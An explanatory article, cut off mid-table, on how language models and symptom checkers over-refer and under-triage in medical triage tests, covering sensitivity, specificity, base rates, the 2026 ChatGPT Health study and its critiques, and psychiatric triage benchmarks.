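# Over-referral by language models in medical triage

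## What triage advice is and how its errors are counted

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs medical care, and from whom. Nurses do it at the entrance of an emergency department and on telephone advice lines. People also do it for themselves when they wonder whether a fever or a sore back can wait. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have put that question to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. By January 2026, more than 40 million people a day were consulting ChatGPT for health advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

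A triage decision's disposition is the action it recommends. Researchers score it against the reference answer that clinicians or published guidelines assigned to the same case. Advice more urgent than the reference answer is an over-referral, which many studies call "over-triage", and it sends people to clinics they did not need. Advice less urgent than the reference answer is under-triage, which leaves people at home when they should have sought care, or sends them somewhere that will treat them too slowly.

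A common scale has four levels:

- home care, with no appointment
- a routine visit within a few weeks
- a visit within 24 to 48 hours
- the emergency department, now

Researchers used this scale in a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched that January. The plain wording above follows *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, an article in the newsletter You Can Know Things. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, uses the clinical terms non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) also has four levels but puts the boundaries at one hour and 24 hours, so advice to see a doctor in a day and a half would be urgent on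 one scale and non-urgent on the other. Many older studies have only three levels: emergency, non-emergency care and self-care. These differences alone make percentages from different studies only loosely comparable.

A triage nurse in an emergency department can supplement the patient's story by measuring pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, pressing on the belly, and noticing that someone looks gray and is sweating. These findings, like laboratory values, are objective data. A chatbot usually has only the person's account, typed by someone who may not know which details matter. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to seek emergency care at once. If they instead report a skipped meal and a quick recovery, with no warning signs, staying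 at home may be enough.

The nurse also answers a narrower question. Everyone in the waiting room has already decided to come, so the nurse mostly decides the order in which doctors will see them. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a reporting framework from January 2026, defines self-triage as advice given before care on whether, how urgently and where to seek it, so staying at home has to be a possible recommendation.

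Some disagreement with the reference answer is inherent in triage. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* that the right disposition for a new complaint may depend on imaging or laboratory findings that nobody has yet, in which case several answers may be defensible. Most tests nevertheless use vignettes, short written patient cases with a single reference answer each. An over-referral therefore gets the same score whether the system judged the case badly or was cautious about something the vignette left open.

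### Cutting the scale in two

Sensitivity, specificity and precision, the usual measures for a medical test, apply to yes-or-no decisions, so researchers have to split a triage scale into two categories before computing them. Schmieding and colleagues split it in two ways, which match questions people face about a health problem, namely whether it is an emergency and whether they need a professional at all.

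Their data include the results of an earlier audit by Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. Symptom checkers are websites and apps, most of them older than chatbots, that give possible diagnoses and triage advice based on the symptoms people enter. The table counts the advice from the 11 checkers in that audit that could recommend all three levels of care.

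| Advice from the checker | Reference answer: emergency | Reference answer: non-emergency | Reference answer: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 103 | 41 | 23 |
| Non-emergency care | 22 | 74 | 46 |
| Self-care | 5 | 13 | 58 |

Correct advice lies on the diagonal. The three cells to its upper right are over-referrals (110 of 385 evaluations, or 29%), and the three to its lower left are under-triage errors (40 evaluations, or 10%). The over-referral rate for the same checkers rises to 54% (69 of 127 evaluations) when only self-care cases are counted. Errors on self-care cases can only be over-referrals, and errors on emergencies can only be under-triage, so the mix of cases in a test partly determines which error looks more common.

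For the cut between emergency care and everything else, let TP (true positives) be the people who need emergency care and get that advice, and FN (false negatives) those who need it and get some other advice. FP (false positives) are those who get the advice without needing it, and TN (true negatives) are all the rest. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

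Sensitivity is the share of people needing a given level of care whom the system tells to seek it. Specificity is the share of people not needing that level of care whom the system does not send there. Precision is the share of people who turn up on the system's advice who needed that level of care.

In the table, TP is 103, FN is 27, FP is 64 and TN is 191, which gives a sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 75% and a precision of 62%. At the lower cut, between seeing any professional and staying at home, sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity drops to 46%. The same advice can be right at one cut and wrong at the other. In 46 evaluations, a checker sent a self-care case to an ordinary appointment, which counts as an unnecessary referral at the lower cut but a correct "no" at the upper one. A study that reports only the emergency decision does not count these referrals as errors.

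Several studies also report a "safety" rate. Ceney and colleagues ran 50 vignettes through 12 checkers in early 2020 and counted advice as safe if it was correct or more urgent than correct. All 141 evaluations of self-care cases counted as safe, although in 51.8% of them the checker recommended a health service that the guidelines did not call for. A safety rate defined this way does not measure over-referral, since a tool that sent everybody to the emergency department would score 100%.

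*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of self-triage and found that definitions of safety vary. Some researchers call advice safe if no adverse event follows, while others want to count the needless fear that overcautious advice can cause. Only two of the 19 studies reported sensitivity, specificity and precision (which they called positive predictive value), and only six published a full table of advice against reference answers like the one above.

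### What the base rate does to precision

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a system treats people who need care and people who do not. Precision depends as well on how many of each there are. The share of all users who need a given level of care is the base rate, and if it is $p$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

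Suppose 1,000 people consult a system and 20 of them have an emergency, an illustrative base rate of 2%. With a sensitivity of 95%, the system sends 19 of the 20 to the emergency department and misses one. With a specificity of 80%, it correctly keeps 784 of the other 980 people away and sends the remaining 196. Of the 215 people it sends, 19 needed to go, which is a precision of 8.8%.

If specificity falls to 50% and sensitivity stays the same, the system still catches 19 emergencies and misses one, but it also sends 490 other people to emergency care, and precision falls to 3.7%. Even the better of these two systems is far from getting most of its emergency referrals right. For half of them to be correct at this base rate, specificity would have to be about 98%.

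Vignette tests overstate precision in real use because they contain so many emergencies. In the 2015 audit, a third of the cases were emergencies, and a system with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a precision of 70% on that mix. The difference between that figure and 8.8% comes entirely from the mix of users. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better to real use, provided the real cases are about as hard as the written ones. That is a large proviso, since textbook cases tend to be clear-cut. Low precision is less of a problem at the lower cut, because more users need some professional care than need an emergency department.

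### Ranking cases and placing the threshold

A triage decision can be modeled as two steps. The system estimates the risk in each case, then recommends care if the estimate exceeds a referral threshold. It can fail at either step.

Ranking is the ability to give urgent cases higher estimates than less urgent ones. A standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Lowering the threshold sends in more emergencies and more non-emergencies, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity but doesn't change the ranking or the area. As an extreme example, iTriage, a symptom checker in the 2015 audit, recommended emergency care for every case, so it had perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and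 its advice did not rank the cases at all.

Over-referral caused by a low threshold needs a different repair from over-referral caused by poor ranking. If a system ranks cases well by urgency, raising its threshold can remove many unnecessary referrals while adding few missed cases. If it cannot tell urgent cases from the rest, moving the threshold only trades unnecessary referrals for missed cases, or the reverse. The fault is harder to identify in chatbots because they normally give advice without a risk estimate. Their threshold is implicit in the wording, so researchers have to infer it from the pattern of errors.

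Symptom checkers' threshold for calling a case an emergency rose sharply between 2015 and 2020. Schmieding and colleagues ran the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit through 22 checkers in 2020. Median accuracy in distinguishing emergencies from other cases barely changed, from 78.6% in 2015 to 80% in 2020, but median sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 51.9% and median specificity rose from 82.1% to 93.3%.

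In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the pooled counts for checkers that could recommend all three levels imply that the 2015 checkers would have sent about 16 of the 20 emergencies and 246 other people to the emergency department. The 2020 checkers would have sent 11 or 12 of the emergencies and 79 others. Whether about 167 fewer unnecessary trips are worth four or five more missed emergencies depends on how bad one considers each kind of error.

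The checkers may also have become somewhat worse at ranking cases by risk. A rough measure of this ability is the index $d'$ from signal detection theory, the sum of $z(\text{sensitivity})$ and $z(\text{specificity})$, where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It estimates how far apart the risk estimates for emergencies and non-emergencies lie, wherever the threshold is. The pooled counts give about 1.5 for 2015 and 1.6 for 2020, which is practically no change. The medians give a fall from about 2.0 to 1.5, though the median sensitivity and median specificity may come from different checkers. Both calculations show a clear shift in threshold. Only eight of the 15 checkers that gave triage advice in 2015 were still available in 2020, so the comparison is more between two markets than between versions of the same products. At the lower threshold, pooled specificity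 for self-care cases was 46% in both years.

### Symptom checkers, laypeople and the first language models

Semigran and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources, 15 for each of the three levels. Two physicians rated each case independently and then settled their disagreements, and a person outside the research team typed the cases into the checkers. The triage advice was right in 57% of 532 evaluations. It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases. Individual checkers ranged from 33%, which a tool would score on this set by giving every case the same answer, to 78%.

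Reactions to the audit were fairly mild at the time. The news release, Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), described the checkers as roughly equal to the telephone triage lines of primary care practices and better than a general internet search. In an editorial published with the audit, *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, Wyatt (2015) thought that some doctors might suggest the tools to patients who could not reach a clinician, for instance on a plane or an oil rig.

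Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, later compared symptom checkers with the people who use them. They reused the 2015 results for the 15 checkers that gave triage advice and, in March 2020, gave the same vignettes, in plainer words, to 91 American adults without medical training. Participants earned four dollars, plus three more if they matched the checkers' average of 58%, which most of them did.

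Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 58.0% for the checkers and 60.9% for the laypeople, but their errors differed. The checkers recognized 80.6% of emergencies and the laypeople 67.5%. On self-care cases the checkers were right 30.6% of the time and the laypeople 46.7%. (The 30.6% averages over checkers, whereas the 33% in the original audit pools all evaluations.) Part of that gap comes from the design of four of the 15 checkers, which never recommended self-care. Without those four, the checkers' figure is 41.8%. The remaining checkers still classified self-care cases as emergencies far more often than the laypeople did, in 18.1% of evaluations against 4.1%. The laypeople were survey participants reading about symptoms, and a frightened person who has those symptoms at home may be less relaxed.

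The 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues compared language models with symptom checkers and laypeople. Of its 19 studies, 14 covered symptom checkers, four covered laypeople and four covered language models; some covered more than one group. The table gives the average share of cases each group triaged correctly at three levels of urgency. It leaves out a fourth level, urgent care, where the figures for models and laypeople each came from a single study.

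| Reference answer | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The models got about one self-care case in nine right, well below untrained people. This low score and their 94.1% on non-emergency cases probably both come from a habit of telling people to see a doctor. A model that gives this advice for nearly everything short of an obvious emergency will get almost all the non-emergency cases right, for much the same reason that iTriage got all the emergencies right. Kopka and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding from the 94.1% that the models reliably identify non-emergency cases.

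This habit is also more specific than general caution. On average, the models failed to recommend emergency care in a third of the emergencies, about as often as laypeople. They had a very low threshold for recommending a professional, but not for recommending the emergency department. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this pattern. Across whole test sets, the models scored between 57.8% and 76.0% and laypeople between 47.3% and 62.4%. But weighting the three rows of the table equally gives averages of about 57% for the models, 58% for laypeople and 62% for checkers. These averages come from different studies with different cases, so their order means little, but the models' apparent lead over laypeople clearly depends on how many self-care cases a test contains.

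The review's evidence on models is thin and old. The 10.8% comes from two studies, with individual results between about 6% and 17%, and the models were mostly of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Three of the four studies of models used fictitious vignettes, and none had patients type in their own symptoms. Seventeen of the review's 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often in the choice of cases.

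In a June 2026 poll, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in the same month, found that 25% use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The models in the 2025 review did worst on the decision about whether to go to a doctor.

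## ChatGPT Health tested with and without examination findings

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began running patient cases through ChatGPT Health two days after it launched on January 7, 2026. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), came out in *Nature Medicine* that February. News coverage focused on emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, led with the finding that the chatbot did not send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it.

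Over-referral got less attention than under-referral, though it was almost three times as common. Among 480 answers to cases with a single correct disposition, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough. The researchers ran every case with and without objective data, so their results show how much the urgency of ChatGPT Health's recommendations depended on that data.

### How the researchers ran the test

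Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 medical fields, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data. They also varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Combining these four details gave 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, for a total of 960 answers. The researchers entered each prompt in a new conversation on the ordinary website. The study log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini.

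The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, state its confidence, and pick one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Both versions of the prompt also opened by asking what "these results might mean", although the symptoms-only version contained no results. Mentioning test results without sharing them gives a chatbot some reason to suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers did not try other wordings, so the effect of this phrase is unknown.

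The published *Peer Review File* explains how the researchers set the reference answers. Ramaswamy collected guidelines for each scenario, and three physicians who co-wrote the study independently chose the level of urgency. Their agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they all used the same guidelines, so their agreement is only weak evidence that outside clinicians would have chosen the same levels.

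Half of the scenarios had one correct level. The other half, the "edge cases", had two adjacent levels that both counted as correct. In 12 of the 15 edge cases, those levels were a visit within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, so no answer could be an over-referral. ChatGPT Health stayed within the accepted range in 96% of edge-case answers, but this is much less impressive than it sounds because accepting two levels made errors less likely.

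Race and gender made no statistically significant difference. In the edge cases, playing down symptoms increased the share of answers that departed from the usual one from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most variants still got the same answer as the others for that vignette. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its output. The reviewer is right, so the number of scenarios is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of answers.

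### Results by level of urgency

The table covers the 15 scenarios with a single correct level.

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Over-referral, symptoms only | Over-referral, with objective data | Under-triage, symptoms only | Under-triage, with objective data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 4 | 95.3% | 34.4% | not possible | not possible |
| Routine visit | 4 | 1.6% | 0% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
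| Visit within 24–48 hours | 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department | 2 | not possible | not possible | 46.9% | 56.2% |

Across both versions, ChatGPT Health over-referred 64.8% of home-care cases and under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack that an inhaler had not stopped and early diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triage errors. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

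After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers also tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 patients to the emergency department. Pooling all six scenarios lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the headline figure reflects the two difficult scenarios tested first more than emergencies in general.

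Objective data raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, or from 131 correct answers to 187. Of the 56 additional correct answers, 39 were for home-care cases. On emergencies, ChatGPT Health gave three fewer correct answers with the data than without. The decline came entirely from the ketoacidosis scenario, where it made no errors from symptoms alone and five with the data. When it explained those five answers, it described the patient's vital signs, potassium or kidney function as reassuring. On the asthma case it did slightly better with the data. Reassuring numbers may have made the advice less urgent even where they should not have, but two scenarios with opposite results are not enough to establish that.

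ChatGPT Health's over-referrals included 35 answers, out of 160, that sent people to the emergency department when they could have seen a doctor within a day or two. Of those 35, 22 concerned a single scenario, sudden weakness on one side of the face. The reference diagnosis was Bell's palsy, a nerve disorder that a layperson can easily mistake for a stroke.

### Deciding who needs a professional at all

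The table below divides the same figures at the lower boundary, between staying at home and seeing any professional. For each version, 176 answers concerned people who needed some professional care and 64 concerned people who did not. In each group of 176, one answer recommended too little care for a case that needed a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The table counts both of these answers as advice to stay at home, though either may have recommended a routine visit.

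| | Symptoms only | With objective data |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a professional and sent to one | 169 of 176 (96%) | 173 of 176 (98%) |
| Did not need a professional but sent to one | 61 of 64 (95%) | 22 of 64 (34%) |
| Specificity | 5% | 66% |
| Precision | 73% | 89% |

In the symptoms-only version, ChatGPT Health sent almost the same share of people to a professional whether they needed one or could stay at home. Its precision was 73%, the same as if it had sent everybody, because 73% of the people in the test needed a professional. With objective data, sensitivity hardly changed, but ChatGPT Health advised two-thirds of the people who could stay at home to do so.

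The difference would matter more if half of all users needed a professional. Precision would then be 50% at the symptoms-only rates, again no better than sending everybody to one, and 74% at the rates with objective data.

The separation between the two groups, measured by $d'$, is about 0.1 for the symptoms-only version and 2.5 for the version with data. The first value is uncertain because it depends on about ten answers that recommended staying at home. In a test this small, a system with a very low threshold for referral could rank cases reasonably well and still refer nearly everyone.

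When given only symptoms, ChatGPT Health clearly distinguished between the higher levels of urgency. It sent 53% of the emergencies to the emergency department, compared with 31% of the cases that needed a visit within a day or two. At most one of the 64 answers for routine-visit cases recommended the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health had trouble with the least urgent cases. In the symptoms-only version, it advised staying at home in six of the 64 answers for people who needed a routine visit, and in three of the 64 for people who needed no visit. At least five of the six came from one odd vignette, in which a man who feels fine mentions routine blood tests but not the abnormal platelet count they found. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a real reversal, but there is also no sign that ChatGPT Health was more likely to advise staying at home when no visit was needed.

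ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have helped a user spot the unnecessary referrals. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes.

### Four complaints behind the 95%

Only four scenarios had home care as the single correct answer. Combining the breakdowns by urgency and by clinical field shows how often ChatGPT Health referred each one.

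| Home-care scenario | Referred, symptoms only | Referred, with objective data |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat with mild fever, age 24 | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Brief "skipped" heartbeats, age 31 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Blood in urine after a half-marathon, age 27 | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Bright red blood on toilet paper, age 27 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

For the first three complaints, adding objective data changed ChatGPT Health's advice from almost always referring the patient to usually or always recommending staying at home. For rectal bleeding, the data made almost no difference. The large average effect therefore comes from three cases. The effect was strong and in the same direction in all three, so it is unlikely to be chance variation in the answers. But the 16 variants of the sore throat case all describe the same complaint, so statistical tests on them cannot show how ChatGPT Health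 would have handled back pain, a rash or a child's earache.

The kind of data probably matters too. The sore throat case included a negative strep test and a tonsil exam, and the skipped heartbeats case included an electrocardiogram that identified them as harmless extra beats. These findings bear directly on the possible cause. The rectal bleeding case included a normal blood pressure and blood tests that showed no anemia, which made serious blood loss unlikely but did not show where the blood was coming from.

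### Is it an error to refer when the reassuring findings are missing?

Both versions of each scenario have the same reference answer. For the home-care cases, this assumes that the objective data only confirm what the history has already shown. A supplement to the study, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, gives the reasoning for each case, which is more convincing for some cases than for others.

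The assumption works fairly well for the sore throat. The patient can eat, drink and breathe normally, and British guidelines say an acute sore throat usually clears up within about a week. But the supplement supports the symptoms-only answer partly with the Centor score, a checklist for the likelihood of a strep infection. Its scoring counts the absence of pus on the tonsils, an examination finding that ChatGPT Health did not have.

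The case of skipped heartbeats is more doubtful. According to the supplement, the argument for a routine visit "rests on the need for initial diagnostic evaluation". The electrocardiogram and blood tests have already provided that evaluation in the version with data, but they haven't been done in the symptoms-only version. There, the supplement cites the patient's youth, heavy coffee drinking and lack of warning signs to justify cutting down on coffee first. That plan is reasonable, but so is an electrocardiogram in the next few weeks.

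Under the American urology guideline, the runner with blood in his urine should rest and then have another urine test. According to the supplement, this requires no visit to a physician. But someone still has to arrange the test and read the result, and for most people a doctor's office does this.

According to the supplement, a visit for the rectal bleeding is acceptable if symptoms persist after four to six weeks of extra fiber and fluids, or if the patient has concerns that call for reassurance. This patient has been bleeding for a month but hasn't tried the extra fiber and fluids, and is worried enough to ask a chatbot.

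The supplement is also inconsistent about missing information. In a scenario about months of fatigue and feeling cold, it counts missing blood tests as a reason to see a doctor, because treatment decisions "cannot even begin without the labs", but it doesn't count a missing electrocardiogram as a reason in the heartbeat scenario. For several of the more urgent edge cases, it explicitly accepts the higher level as the safe default when a chatbot cannot check something.

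A good counterargument is that clinicians do classify such complaints from the history alone, and the vignettes explicitly ruled out many warning signs. British cancer guidelines do not call for even a stool test for people under 50 who have rectal bleeding without abdominal pain or weight loss. The supplement describes it as low-value care to send every such patient to a physician before trying simple treatment.

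On balance, the 95.3% is a poor measure of how badly ChatGPT Health judged these cases. It gives the same weight to a routine appointment for palpitations as to an emergency department visit for a sore throat, and family doctors would probably disagree about at least two of the four reference answers. The figure is a better guide to what would happen to patients like these. Someone with harmless extra heartbeats and no electrocardiogram would have been sent to a doctor every time, even if the advice was defensible.

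The results with objective data also rule out the simplest account of over-referral, that the system never tells anyone to stay at home. Given suitable findings, it did so in 42 of 64 answers. Whether it could have got there by asking a few questions is unknown, because the prompt did not let it ask any. (CARE-Bench, a later test, lets models do so.)

### The dispute over forced choice

Pulse reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said that it continuously updates the model. At launch, the company had said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues responded to this disclaimer during peer review, saying that such products still function as triage tools for the people who consult them.

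Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a group led from Macquarie University in Sydney, made the objection about typical use much more specific. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they argue that the prompt resembles an exam because it asks for a single letter, forbids questions and demands a confidence score. Patients do not impose these requirements, which may change the advice.

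An earlier version of the paper, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, reported only the first experiment, which seemed to support a broad form of this criticism. The researchers gave five models 17 new scenarios, once in the exam format and once as ordinary patient messages with free-text answers. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with ordinary messages.

Answer format had the largest effect in an asthma case. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it in 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

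The second experiment used the standard variant of Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 vignettes, and free text no longer had an advantage. Six models answered both the original prompts and patient-style rewrites, which a physician had checked for changes in content or urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
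| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In a fourth condition, the researchers kept the original wording but removed the exam instructions. Accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 81.4% for the original prompts on the matching runs, so the instructions made little difference on average. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore narrowed their claim that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure, changing "not" to "not only" in the paper's title.

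Every free-text answer behind the 50% figure told the patient to be seen the same day. The four-level scale has no same-day level, so the two language models that graded the answers classified them as "24 to 48 hours", which counts as under-triage. Sixty percent of free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. The test ended there, so it did not include the reply a patient could give in a real conversation.

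This makes the 51.6% a much weaker estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The rate depends on a few borderline cases and on how a grader translates advice into letters. But this doesn't show that the emergencies were handled safely, since advice to see someone today is less urgent than advice to go to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes on the standard variants.

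The new results also cast doubt on Ramaswamy and colleagues' defense that tidy, complete vignettes are a best case and error rates with real users would probably be higher. In the rerun, patient-style wording with a forced letter answer produced slightly better results than the tidy original. However, the rewrites kept every fact, and real patients leave facts out. The argument may still hold for over-referral, because an incomplete message is likely to contain fewer reassuring details.

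Much less of the dispute concerns over-referral. Requiring a one-letter answer could in principle inflate it. For example, proper home-care advice for a sore throat is to stay at home but see someone if it is no better in a week, and a model limited to one letter might choose the routine visit. But the answer format cannot by itself explain why over-referral fell from 95% to 34% when the researchers added objective data, because both versions of each scenario required a letter.

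Overall accuracy also gives some indirect evidence about whether forced choice increases unnecessary referrals. Eight of the 60 vignettes are home-care cases, so a system that over-referred them as often as ChatGPT Health did would gain almost nine percentage points in accuracy by getting all eight right. Neither free-text condition raised accuracy. Extra errors on other vignettes could have hidden some improvement, and the six models may have over-referred less to begin with, but a large effect would have been hard to miss.

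The audit of the graders poses a more serious challenge to the over-referral figures. The physician who checked the rewrites also reviewed 15 disputed model answers and chose the level of advice that would have been appropriate for each. Only six of those choices fell within the study's accepted range. This is one person's opinion on a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with hard cases, but it suggests that the high agreement among the three original physicians might not extend to physicians outside the study.

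Before publication, a reviewer raised the forced-choice criticism with Ramaswamy and colleagues, suggesting that they let the model answer freely and sort the answers afterwards. They replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had chosen letters to make the scoring reproducible and less subjective. The later disagreements between graders show that this was a real advantage. The team also acknowledged that forced letters might suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would normally give, and added this to the paper's limitations. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced that the team would keep testing updated versions and extend the work to children, medication safety and languages other than English.

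### The same vignettes on other systems

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' rerun shows that ChatGPT Health was not unusually inaccurate. The six general-purpose models scored between 80.8% and 85.8% on the original prompts, and ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same vignettes. However, models with similar scores can make different mixes of errors.

Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, separated the two kinds of error. They ran 78 vignettes from the study, including the later emergencies and psychiatric cases, on four small models that anyone can download. They compared the answers with those Ramaswamy and colleagues had recorded from ChatGPT Health. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

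| Model | Correct | Over-referrals | Under-triage errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 66 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 12 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 39 | 5 | 34 |

Marimuthu and colleagues report over-referral rates of 6.4% to 15.4%, well below the 64.8% for home-care cases. The main reason is that the emergency department was an accepted answer in 40 of the 78 vignettes, so over-referral was impossible in those cases. Among the other 38, the rate was 21% for ChatGPT Health and 32% for Qwen2.5.

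Evidently, not all language models lean towards referral. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 mostly made the opposite error, and a user who followed their advice would have stayed away from care far too often. Both are small models that did badly on the test overall, so they are a weak guide to larger systems. But their results show that a low over-referral rate can come from a general tendency to underestimate urgency.

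Adding objective data improved accuracy for four of the five systems, by 15 percentage points for ChatGPT Health and 18 for DeepSeek-R1, but lowered Mistral's by 10 points. Changing the prompt affected accuracy about as much. When Marimuthu and colleagues limited the explanation to two or three sentences, Mistral's accuracy rose from 59% to 74%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 50% to under 30%.

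## Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric urgency

A strep test or an electrocardiogram often changed ChatGPT Health's advice from seeing a doctor to staying at home. Psychiatry has few such tests. No blood test shows whether someone is likely to attempt suicide tonight, so clinicians judge urgency mostly from what people tell them, how they behave and what their relatives report. The Crisis Triage Rating Scale, which psychiatrists used in *Urgent and Nonurgent Presentations to a Psychiatric Emergency Service in Nigeria*, has three items, none of them a measurement: how dangerous patients are to themselves or others, how much support they have, and how far they cooperate. Molina-López, Cruz-Islas and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and reliability of a novel Color-Risk Psychiatric Triage*, blamed the difficulty of classifying psychiatric emergencies partly on "high inter-subjectivity", meaning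 the answer depends on who is judging.

Missing measurements usually matter less when a chatbot reads about despair or paranoia than when it reads about palpitations. Exceptions include delirium, drug poisoning and severe eating disorders, where pulse and blood chemistry matter a great deal. If chatbots over-refer psychiatric cases too, missing measurements cannot fully explain over-referral.

In a small early test, *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage*, Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues (2025) gave 22 psychiatric vignettes to three GPT-4 models. Compared with nurse practitioners, the models recommended four unnecessary hospital admissions and missed no necessary ones. The main evidence comes from *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test that also examined what kind of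 mistake the chatbots were making.

### How the researchers built the cases

The study used four levels of urgency:

- A: self-care, or an appointment already booked for the next week or two
- B: an assessment within a week
- C: an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- D: emergency care now

The lower steps on this scale are smaller than those on the scale used for ChatGPT Health. Moving someone from A to B may bring an appointment forward by only a few days.

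The researchers chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression with risk to the patient's children. For each combination, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote one case at each of four urgency levels, for a total of 112. The intended level was set before the model wrote each case and served as the reference answer. A psychiatrist on the team reviewed all the cases. The model then turned each one into a message of about 560 words from the patient or a relative, under instructions to include everything that could affect the urgency.

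Most of the trials took place in March 2026. The researchers sent each message to 15 chatbots from eight companies, through programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. The chatbots had to pick a level and could not ask questions. Six of the 1,680 trials have no result for technical reasons. Fifty doctors rated summaries of the same cases, with at least five ratings per case.

### Errors at each level

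The table pools the answers of all 15 chatbots. Its individual cells are calculated from the accuracy and error rates that Weilnhammer and colleagues published.

| Reference answer | Chatbot chose A | Chatbot chose B | Chatbot chose C | Chatbot chose D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
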